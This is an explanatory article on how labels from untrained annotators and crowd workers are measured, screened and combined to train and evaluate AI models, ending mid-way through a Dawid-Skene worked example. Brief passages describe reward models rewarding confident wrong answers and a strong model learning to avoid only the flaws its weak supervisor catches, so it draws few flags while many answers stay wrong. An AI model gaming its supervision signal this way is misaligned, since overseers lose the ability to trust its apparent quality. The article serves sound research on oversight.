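# Labels from untrained annotators as a supervision signal for AI models

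## Untrained annotators and how label quality is measured

Data annotation means attaching labels to data, such as photographs, sentences or answers from an AI model, so that someone can train or test a model on them. The annotator who assigns the labels is usually a person, but sometimes another model. An untrained annotator is one without expertise in the task, even if they have expertise in something else. A surgeon who reviews computer code, for example, is an untrained annotator.

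Developers use untrained annotators mainly because experts cost more and are harder to find. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25,000 workers supplied roughly 14 million annotations for ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision. They worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Volunteers do similar work for scientific projects such as Galaxy Zoo, and people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer are annotators too.

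### From a label to a training signal

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (such as identifying a plant's species), evaluation (such as judging how good an essay is) and production (making something new, such as a caption). The judgements that matter most for supervising a model are categories, flags and preferences.

When a label is a category, the developer can train the model on it directly. The developer gives the model an item, compares its prediction with the recorded label, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that label more probable next time. If the label is wrong, the adjustment makes a wrong answer more probable.

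A flag is an annotator's statement that an item contains a flaw, such as a false claim, a bug, or a step that doesn't follow. Developers can train a flaw detector on flags or lower a model's reward whenever an annotator flags its answer. In a 2025 post about a flawed ChatGPT update, OpenAI described a similar method, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An answer with no click may be good, or the user may have moved on.

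Preferences take a longer route. The annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, so each record holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. From many such records the developer trains a reward model, which assigns a score r(x, y) to any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

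An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, and a one-point lead raises that to 73%. Training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the choices annotators made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so annotators don't have to rate answers in absolute terms. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits those choices will also reward confidence.

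### One annotator, 1,000 answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 200 of which are flawed. An annotator reads them all and flags 68 as flawed, 60 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Sound | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are really flawed: 60 of 68, or 88%. Recall is the share of really flawed items that the annotator flags: 60 of 200, or 30%. The 8 sound answers with a flag are false flags, and the 140 flawed answers without one are missed flaws. (Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but which is which depends on whether the author counts a flaw or a pass as the positive result.)

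So this annotator's flags are usually right, but the annotator misses most of the flawed answers. An answer picked at random has a 20% chance of being flawed. That chance rises to 88% if the annotator flagged the answer, but falls only to 15% if they didn't, since 140 of the 932 unflagged answers are flawed.

The confusion matrix, which gives the probability that the annotator reports each possible label for each true label, shows where this asymmetry comes from. Here the annotator flags 30% of flawed answers and 1% of sound ones. A flag is 30 times as likely on a flawed answer as on a sound one, so it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 30, from 0.25 to 7.5. The annotator leaves 70% of flawed answers and 99% of sound ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds by only 0.71, from 0.25 to 0.18.

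Precision, unlike the confusion matrix, also depends on how common flaws are, so a precision figure from one batch of answers does not apply to a batch with a different flaw rate. If the same annotator labels 1,000 answers from a better model, and only 20 are flawed, the annotator flags 6 flawed answers and about 10 sound ones, and precision drops to 38%.

With more categories, the matrix has more entries, and their pattern shows what kinds of errors an annotator makes. *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise* (Zhao, 2026) gives invented examples for sorting texts into positive, negative and neutral. An expert is right 92% of the time whatever the true label. A biased annotator calls half of the positive texts negative, and a spammer gives each answer a third of the time regardless of the text. Annotators' matrices are normally unknown, but the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical model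 from 1979, estimates both the matrices and the true labels from the reported labels alone.

Coverage is the share of items that receive any label. In the running example, it depends on how the developer interprets silence. If silence means "sound", coverage is 100% and 852 of the 1,000 labels are correct, which leaves 148 wrong labels in the training data. That is an accuracy of 85%, compared with 80% for an annotator who never flags anything. If silence means "no label", coverage is 6.8% and only 8 labels are wrong, but the training data has no examples labelled "sound".

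### Random and systematic error

All these figures depend on each item having a true label, meaning a correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. Harvey and colleagues point out that the true label may be contested, or that there may be no single true label. They also distinguish five problems that can look identical in the finished data. The annotator may not have followed the instructions, the instructions may be too vague, or the item may not contain enough information to label it. The judgement may depend on personal values. The annotator may also be the wrong kind, as when a model fills in a survey of human preferences. Retraining annotators helps with the first problem but not with items that lack the information needed to label them.

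For training, the distinction between random and systematic errors matters more. Errors are random if, among items with the same true label, they are unrelated to the items' features, and systematic if they depend on those features. Suppose two annotators both have the confusion matrix in the table above. One is inattentive and misses 70% of flaws, regardless of type. The other reliably spots wrong dates and broken sentences but cannot follow algebra, and 140 of the 200 flaws are algebra mistakes. The inattentive annotator's 60 catches are a fair sample of all the flaws, while the other's include no algebra mistakes.

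Errors can be "random" in this sense and still fall mostly in one direction, since the distracted annotator fails to flag something far more often than they flag something wrongly. Usage varies, and Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, also count the habitual overuse of one label as systematic.

Recovering each item's true label from untrained annotators' labels is a different goal from training a model that does the task well. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a family of systems for each goal. One first estimates the true labels and then trains a model on the estimates. The other trains a model directly on the raw labels, often estimating the annotators' confusion matrices during training.

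A model can do well on labels even when nobody can tell which ones need correcting. Suppose answers of a certain type are always flawed, and annotators who must give a verdict on each one make random errors 30% of the time. With one verdict per answer, no one can tell which verdicts are wrong. But "flawed" is still the more common label for that type, and a model that sees enough examples will learn it. Reidsma and Carletta base their case on the point that a model learns from patterns and random error contains none.

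Conversely, an expert could confirm all 60 flaws caught by the annotator who cannot follow algebra, and a model trained on those labels would still never have seen an algebra mistake marked as a flaw. If the developer then tests the model against more labels from the same annotator, reproducing the annotator's blind spot raises the model's score. Reidsma and Carletta warn that patterned errors like these can make performance look better than it is.

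### Agreement, and why it does not prove accuracy

Agreement between annotators is a popular measure of label quality largely because, unlike precision and recall, it can be computed without true labels for any items. The simplest version is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, but some of those matches happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* repeats an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

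Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label,

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example in which two observers make yes-or-no judgements on ten items. One says yes twice, the other four times, and they agree on six items. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and both no with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the expected agreement A_e is 0.56. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09, which means that agreeing on six of the ten items is only slightly better than chance.

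Krippendorff's own coefficient, alpha, is calculated from disagreement: α = 1 − D_o/D_e. In the same data, the observers disagree on four of ten items, so D_o is 0.4. D_e is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from all twenty (6 yes, 14 no) differ, which is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 0.095. It differs slightly from kappa here because alpha pools the annotators' habits and kappa keeps them apart. This example shows that James (2026) is mistaken in *Counting on Consensus*, a recent guide to these measures, to treat the two as equivalent for two annotators with complete data on plain categories. Alpha is practical because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, as crowd data usually require. It can also count a near miss on a rating scale as less of a disagreement than a large difference.

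Many researchers treat 0.8 on such a scale as a pass mark. Reidsma and Carletta trace the figure to content analysts of the 1970s, who wanted to correlate variables. They see no reason why reaching it should mean that data is fit for training a model.

Agreement between annotators can be a badly misleading measure of label quality. If two annotators share the weakness in algebra and flag exactly the same 68 of the 1,000 answers, their kappa is a perfect 1, but they miss 140 of the 200 flaws. Two distracted annotators with the same precision and recall as before, but whose lapses are independent, agree on about 900 answers. Chance alone would give 873, so their kappa is only 0.21. Yet together they catch about 102 flaws, with about 16 false flags, which makes them more useful than the pair with perfect agreement.

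Agreement measures reliability (whether a second annotator would give the same label), not validity (whether the label is correct). Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Harvey and colleagues write that treating agreement as evidence of validity "is a mistake", since annotators may all misread a vague instruction in the same way. This mistake is easier to make when the annotators are models. Zhao imagines a model that scores the same essays five times, with a kappa of 0.98 between its own runs and 0.45 against human experts. Low agreement is still worth investigating, because if two annotators disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

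### When the model knows more than the annotator

Measuring quality against human labels works best when humans are better at the task than the model. James notes that human labels are no longer an unquestioned gold standard once models match or surpass people. When a strong model and an untrained annotator disagree, either one may be wrong.

People who could not have solved a problem themselves may still notice some flaws in a solution, such as a contradiction halfway through. Their labels would then look like those in the running example, where most flags are right but the absence of a flag is little evidence that an answer is correct. Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies whether a strong model can learn from such a supervisor and become more accurate than the supervisor. The risk is that a model learns to avoid only the 60 flaws this annotator catches, in which case it would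 draw almost no flags, but 140 of its 1,000 answers would still be wrong.

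## Choosing the annotators and designing the task

Much of the confidence in untrained annotators comes from one early experiment. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. The workers rated the emotions in news headlines and the similarity of pairs of words, judged whether one sentence follows from another, decided which of two events happened first, and picked the right sense of "president" in a paragraph. Ten workers labelled each item, and all 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

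On the six emotions, one expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the other experts' ratings, compared with 0.42 for one worker's. Averaging several workers' ratings raised the correlation, and on average four workers were needed to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear.

The workers voted when the answer was a category. Their vote was right on 89.7% of the sentence pairs, while experts agree with one another 91% to 96% of the time on such pairs. For the word "president", the vote differed from the expert label on one of 177 items. The experts had mislabeled an Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with that label.

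Snow and colleagues also trained a simple emotion classifier on one worker label per headline. On five of the seven rating scales, it did better than a classifier trained on one expert's labels. They suggested that a single expert's habits affect the whole dataset, while labels from many workers mix different habits. But both classifiers were poor. Their average correlations with the experts' ratings were 0.14 and 0.12, so this is weak evidence.

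Snow and colleagues chose five tasks that non-experts could learn, and all five need little more than a good command of English. Their figure of four non-experts to match one expert comes from rating headlines, so we can't use it to estimate how many non-experts it would take to check a proof.

### Crowd workers, experts or language models

The alternative to crowd annotators is now often a language model, rather than an expert as it was in 2008. In recent comparisons, the better models usually outperform the crowd.

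Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes, from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, each labelled 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models, the newest from April 2026, did the same using the same written instructions. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts each.

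On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61. Every model except the oldest had an agreement with the students of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did on both groups of tasks.

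This means the models agree with careful people about as much as careful people agree with each other, but it doesn't make them as good as a trained team. Nakamura and colleagues note that their benchmark is probably too low because the students had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) measured annotators' accuracy against reference answers. The annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, nobody in particular (as in "if anyone calls, tell them I'm out") or one specific person. Crowd workers who described themselves as skilled in English language scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. Seven local students with good results in linguistics scored 80.8%, although English was not their first language. With so few students, their lead over the crowd workers is not statistically significant.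 The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one of the 73 people did better.

The gap between groups also depends on the kind of label they give. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) collected four sets of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, annotators picked the topics the reviewer judged in each sentence (food, service, price and so on) and whether each judgement was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that name the thing judged. The researchers then trained the same language model on each set and tested it against expert labels. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

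| Who labelled the training data | Topics only | Topics and exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Using expert labels instead of crowd labels adds six points on the harder task but makes hardly any difference on the simpler one.

Price used to be the main reason to use a crowd, but it is now a weak one. Donhauser and colleagues paid about £0.41 per sentence for three crowd labels. They estimate that labeling a sentence with a model costs at most a quarter of a US cent on one's own hardware and about 36 cents with an expensive commercial model. The better reasons to pay people now are to learn what people prefer or to have a model checked by someone who does not share its mistakes.

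### Writing the instructions

Better instructions can improve labels more than better annotators do. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules about what counts, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts again, which may explain part of the gain. But agreement between the students and most of the recent models also rose, and the models retained nothing from the first round. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

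Unclear instructions are especially harmful because they cause systematic errors. In the restaurant study, two students thought they had to label every topic, so they marked topics as "neutral" even when the sentence never mentioned them. Agreement among students fell to about 0.5 in two of the five batches, compared with more than 0.8 in the others. The final labels were still usable, probably because three students labelled each sentence and the majority decided. If most of the annotators had made the same mistake, it would have ended up in the final labels. Donhauser and colleagues added a warning to the crowd workers' version of the instructions.

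It also helps to know what an annotator was reacting to. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled sentences that express an evaluation, and the researchers could not tell whether a label referred to something stated or implied. They recommend telling annotators which of these counts and asking them to mark the words behind each label. Marking the words would also make a flag on a model's answer much easier to check. The restaurant study found that crowd workers are bad at marking exact words, so a developer should treat the marked passage as an explanation and not as a label to train on.

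Some categories remain hard to tell apart even with written definitions. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), annotators worked from written definitions of "cloudy" images (substantial cloud overlap) and "obscured" ones (mostly or completely hidden). Of the votes on images that the reference annotator had called cloudy, 59% were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". Every annotator with more than thirty votes on the reference images showed the same confusion. When annotators all disagree with the reference labels in the same way, the problem may be the definition or the one person who supplied those labels.

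Human annotators can also reveal contradictions in the instructions. Hartmann told annotators to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but also that statements about all members of a group are generic. Many people applied the general rule and were marked wrong, while the models tended to follow the explicit one, so a developer who used only models might not have noticed the contradiction. Counting the people's answers as correct would have raised the better annotators' average only from 78.5% to 79.7%, so the contradiction explains little of the gap between them and the models. Hartmann has since revised the scheme.

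The order of the items also matters. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in photographs taken in clear, cloudy and very murky water. Volunteers who started with a clear photograph learned what kinds of objects to expect, so they did better on the murky photographs than volunteers who started with a murky one.

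### Screening people

Platforms let a developer filter workers by what they say about themselves and by how often earlier clients accepted their work. Neither filter is reliable. Hartmann's self-described language experts did no better than anyone else, and workers with good approval records can still do very poor work.

For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) recruited 124 native English speakers with approval rates above 90% on Prolific, a platform for research participants. The workers marked errors in short hotel summaries written by a language model. The researchers ran three pilot studies first and paid a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks, items with an obvious answer. In one check, the hotel was in Dubai and the summary mentioned views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks.

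Experts reviewed a sample of 60 marked errors and found that 28 were real errors, a precision of 47%. Untrained annotators in general therefore can't be assumed to be as accurate as the one in the running example, whose flags are right 88% of the time. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as false when they could not quickly find it in a long hotel description. A flag is more likely to be right when the annotator can see the flaw in the answer itself than when they have to search another document to find it.

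Annotators can pass a screening check and still work carelessly. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), workers rated how confident phrases sound, from 0 to 100. The researchers rejected workers whose ratings of test phrases were far from experts' ratings. Some of those who passed still gave 100 to a sentence in which the speaker says they can't answer.

Attention checks also don't test whether annotators have the knowledge the task requires. They can catch an annotator who isn't reading, but an attentive annotator who cannot follow algebra will notice a false statement that the Hudson River is in Dubai and still miss every algebra mistake. To detect this lack of knowledge, the developer needs test items that resemble the real flaws. The developer can also use these items to estimate recall.

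General experience is a weak guide to who will annotate best. In the underwater study, people who had done this kind of outlining before were on average closer to the reference answers. But the best annotations of the 15 photographs came from 14 different people, and only four of them (29%) had such experience, compared with 21% of all the volunteers.

Selecting people by their results on the task itself works better, but it may help less than asking more people. Hartmann removed annotators who had done worse than chance on certain items and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The annotators he kept averaged 78.5%, and that figure is inflated because he selected and scored them on largely the same answers. A majority vote among all 48 students and self-described language experts, with nobody removed, scored 86.2%.

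### Workers who use a language model

A developer who pays for human labels may get a model's labels instead. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.)

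How often crowd workers use language models for written answers depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, accepting only people with approval rates above 98%. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and asked them whether they had used AI. By these signs, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for written answers. Xu and Malkin could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors could hardly explain a gap that large.

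The countermeasures had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

All this evidence concerns written answers, but a label is usually a click. Workers who use a model to write may not use one to choose a label. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. Current models answered that question correctly, so many of the suspected users who got it wrong had probably clicked without reading.

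Careless clicks are mostly random errors, while labels copied from a language model share that model's errors. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a simple model of a crowd. Two workers who copy from language models can give the same wrong answer because the language models learned from similar data, so their labels stay correlated even among items with the same true label. If three annotators each miss 70% of flaws and their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw 34% of the time. If all three copy from one model that misses 70% of flaws, they all miss a given flaw 70% of the time, and the developer gains nothing by paying for the second and third labels.

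When workers answer by clicking an option, their writing style can't reveal whether they copied a language model, so Zhang and colleagues look for information that a language model could not have supplied. The developer first has a model answer the same questions. A worker then gains a point for matching another worker's answer to the same question, and loses a point for matching that worker's answer to a different question on which the model gave the same answer. Someone who only copies that model will match equally often in both cases and score about zero, while someone who reads the questions should match more often on the same question.

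This method works against workers who copy or guess on some of their questions, but not reliably against those who blend their own judgement with the model's answer. It also requires workers to know something the model doesn't. If the model were always right, honest workers with random errors would score zero too, because their answers would have nothing in common beyond the model's answers. The method is therefore least useful where the model is much better at the task than the workers.

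Some developers show annotators a model's suggestions and ask them to correct the mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers who assigned themes to quotations from community meetings. Workers who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels, and they were no faster than workers who saw none. The model also scored higher when it was graded against the resulting labels. A developer who wants independent labels should collect them before showing anyone a suggestion.

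### Letting annotators say "I don't know"

Annotators can also decline to label an item, or say how sure they are, which lets the developer give up some coverage for higher precision. Suppose the annotator in the running example is certain about 40 of the 68 flags, and 39 of those are right, as are 21 of the other 28. Keeping only the certain flags raises precision from 88% to 97.5% and lowers recall from 30% to 19.5%. But if the annotator's certainty were unrelated to accuracy, dropping 28 flags would lower recall by about as much without raising precision.

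An "unsure" button can help even more with the answers that have no flag. Suppose that 350 of the 1,000 answers contain algebra, including the 140 with algebra mistakes. If the annotator who cannot follow algebra clicks "unsure" on all 350, 582 answers are left without a flag, and none of them is flawed. Without the button, 15% of the unflagged answers were flawed. Coverage falls to 65% and the training data contains no algebra, but the developer now knows that algebra is missing. The button doesn't help the inattentive annotator, who doesn't know which flaws they missed.

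Some evidence supports offering annotators an "unsure" option. In a study described in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), 480 people looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The paper cites earlier work which found that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage laziness and that it identifies difficult items that models also struggle with.

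It is less clear whether people know when they are right. According to the literature review in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), several studies found annotators' confidence ratings generally reliable, but unskilled people tend to overestimate themselves. Such overconfidence is a particular problem with untrained annotators.

The underwater study is a good test of whether volunteers' confidence predicts their accuracy, because its reference outlines came from clear photographs of the same scenes. The volunteers rated their confidence in each object they outlined. These ratings were weakly related to accuracy in clear and moderately cloudy water (a rank correlation of 0.26) and unrelated to it in very murky water. Discarding outlines below a confidence threshold never gave better results than keeping them all, because it also removed many good ones.

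Annotators who did worse were sometimes more confident. The volunteers who saw a murky photograph first did worse on murky scenes than those who started with a clear one, yet their average confidence on those scenes was about 0.55, compared with about 0.3 in the other groups. People who had seen what the water could hide were more cautious. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers with AI suggestions generally reported more confidence but did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

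Agreement between people was a better guide in the underwater study. Keeping only the areas that enough volunteers had outlined matched or beat the results of the best individual annotators, provided the threshold suited the murkiness of the water. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar result for hate speech on German-language TikTok. An expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Keeping only unanimous items is another way to trade coverage for precision, and it doesn't require annotators to judge themselves. However, agreement can't recover what everyone misses, and nearly all the volunteers missed the same objects in the murkiest photographs.

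AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether weighting human judgements by the raters' confidence would improve alignment when the model knows more than the raters. This is still an open question for training AI models. The results from murky water suggest caution, because confidence was least informative where the task was hardest.

### Disagreement and ambiguous items

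Nakamura and colleagues argue that when an annotator often disagrees with the others, the cause is often the items rather than the annotator. When two of their three students agreed on a text, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time on the more reliable tasks, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts where the two students disagreed, as did the crowd workers. Careless individuals alone would not explain why all three groups disagreed more on the same texts.

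That pattern shows that something about the texts matters, but not that they are ambiguous. A hard question with one right answer would also divide people, just as the murky photographs divided the volunteers even though the objects were there. Better evidence for ambiguity is that agreement rose when Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules. But they point out that a rule forcing unclear cases into one category can raise agreement and make the labels less valid.

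A developer can often tell difficult items from ambiguous ones by giving a few disputed items to someone with more knowledge or information. If that person can settle them, the items were difficult, and the developer needs better annotators. If informed people still disagree, the developer needs a clearer rule or has to accept that the item has no single true label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several language models on a trial batch and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. This takes little work, but it misses items that all the models get wrong in the same way.

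For the items that remain ambiguous, they propose reporting a range. If 200 of 1,000 texts clearly belong to a category and another 100 could go either way, the true share is between 20% and 30%. They advise counting a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because extra ambiguous texts only widen the range, while too few can leave the true share outside it.

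## Combining several people's labels

If an item has one right answer but its annotators disagree, the developer needs a rule for choosing a label. The simplest rule is majority vote, which picks the label that most annotators chose.

### Majority vote and the number of labels per item

Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of labelling an answer correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. The total is 83.7%, so voting cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%.

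How much further labels help depends on how good the annotators are. The table gives the accuracy of the majority.

| Accuracy of each annotator | 3 labels | 5 labels | 9 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 79% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

A majority vote of fifteen annotators who are each right 60% of the time is slightly less accurate than one annotator who is right 80% of the time. If annotators are usually wrong, as they may be on a trick question, adding more votes makes the majority less likely to be right.

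A developer can save money by ending a vote as soon as it is decided. In a vote among five annotators, three matching labels settle the result. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, reaching three takes 3.9 labels on average. Accuracy stays at 83.7% because the remaining votes could not have changed the result.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The majority is right if all three are right (32.4%), if the best annotator and exactly one of the others are right (43.2%), or if only the two weaker ones are right (3.6%). The total is 79.2%, so the developer would get more accurate labels by using only the best annotator's.

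To repair this, the developer has to work out how much each vote should change the odds of a flaw. Suppose for now that half of all answers are flawed, and that an annotator with accuracy p is equally accurate on flawed and sound answers. This annotator says "flawed" with probability p if the answer is flawed and 1 − p if it is sound, so that verdict multiplies the odds of a flaw by p/(1 − p). The verdict "sound" divides the odds by the same number. If errors are independent, the developer can multiply the factors for all the annotators, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

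log odds of a flaw = (sum of w_j for annotators who say "flawed") − (sum of w_j for annotators who say "sound")

w_j = log(p_j / (1 − p_j))

The best label is "flawed" if the result is positive and "sound" if it is negative. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1981) with proving that a suitably weighted vote is optimal.

In the example, the best annotator has a weight of log(9) = 2.20 and the others have log(1.5) = 0.41 each. The two weaker annotators have a combined weight of 0.81, so they cannot outvote the best one, and accuracy returns to 90%. Outvoting the best annotator would take six of them. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Here the two weaker annotators should win when they agree, so a plain majority vote is the best rule, with an accuracy of 82.6%.

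An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, and the developer can use their answers by reversing them.

When one label is more common than the other, the sum must also include the log odds of a flaw before anyone has voted. Including them can overturn a majority. If 20% of answers are flawed, and two of three annotators, each right 70% of the time, say "flawed", the odds of a flaw are 0.25 × 7/3 = 0.58. The probability of a flaw is then 37%, so the answer is probably sound.

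Purificato and colleagues found that when annotators are equally accurate and right more than half the time, majority vote gives the best possible label on every item if and only if the rarer label's share of the items is larger than the annotators' error rate. With a share of 20% and an error rate of 30%, majority vote falls short. In a simulation with those figures, it was right on 78.6% of items, while the best rule was right on 84.1%.

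All of this requires knowing how accurate the annotators are. If an expert has labelled some of the same items, the developer can count each annotator's errors. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) points out that the Dawid-Skene model leads to the same formula but estimates the error rates without expert labels.

Simpler ways of scoring annotators may achieve little. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators who check whether a product belongs in a category. One rule automatically updated a reliability score for each annotator and chose the answer with the higher total score. It barely improved on majority vote, while the Dawid-Skene model recovered the labels much better. A classifier trained on the Dawid-Skene labels also performed better.

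### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene wrote their 1979 model for doctors' assessments of patients. It uses a full confusion matrix for each annotator instead of a single accuracy.

Let p_k be the share of items whose true label is k, and let c_j(k, l) be the probability that annotator j reports label l when the true label is k. The label that annotator j actually gave item i is x_ij. The model rests on two assumptions: an annotator's confusion matrix is the same for every item, and the annotators' answers are independent of one another once the true label is given. The probability of an item's labels is then a product over annotators for each possible true label. Since nobody knows the true label, the model adds up the possibilities:

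P(all labels) = ∏_i Σ_k p_k ∏_j c_j(k, x_ij)

This is the likelihood, and the aim is to find the shares and confusion matrices that maximize it. The developer could count each annotator's errors if they knew the true labels, or calculate how probable each true label is if they knew the confusion matrices. They know neither, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two calculations.

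The expectation step takes the current shares and confusion matrices and calculates q_i(k), the probability that item i has true label k:

q_i(k) = p_k ∏_j c_j(k, x_ij) / Σ_m p_m ∏_j c_j(m, x_ij)

The maximization step then recounts the errors using these probabilities. An item that is 80% likely to be flawed counts as 0.8 of a flawed item and 0.2 of a sound one:

p_k = average of q_i(k) over all items

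c_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over the items that annotator j labelled l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all the items that annotator j labelled)

Here is one round with three annotators and five items, where 1 means "flawed" and 0 means "sound".

| Item | A | B | C | Majority | Chance of a flaw after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 87% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
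| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% |

The calculation starts by treating the majority's labels as true, which makes items 1 and 2 flawed and the other three sound. With so few items, some counts would give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so the developer adds one to every count (add-one smoothing). A flagged both flawed items and one of the three sound items, so A's estimated probability of flagging an item is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75 if the item is flawed and (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.4 if it is sound. These probabilities are 0.75 and 0.2 for B, and 0.5 and 0.4 for C. The estimated share of flawed items is (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 3/7.

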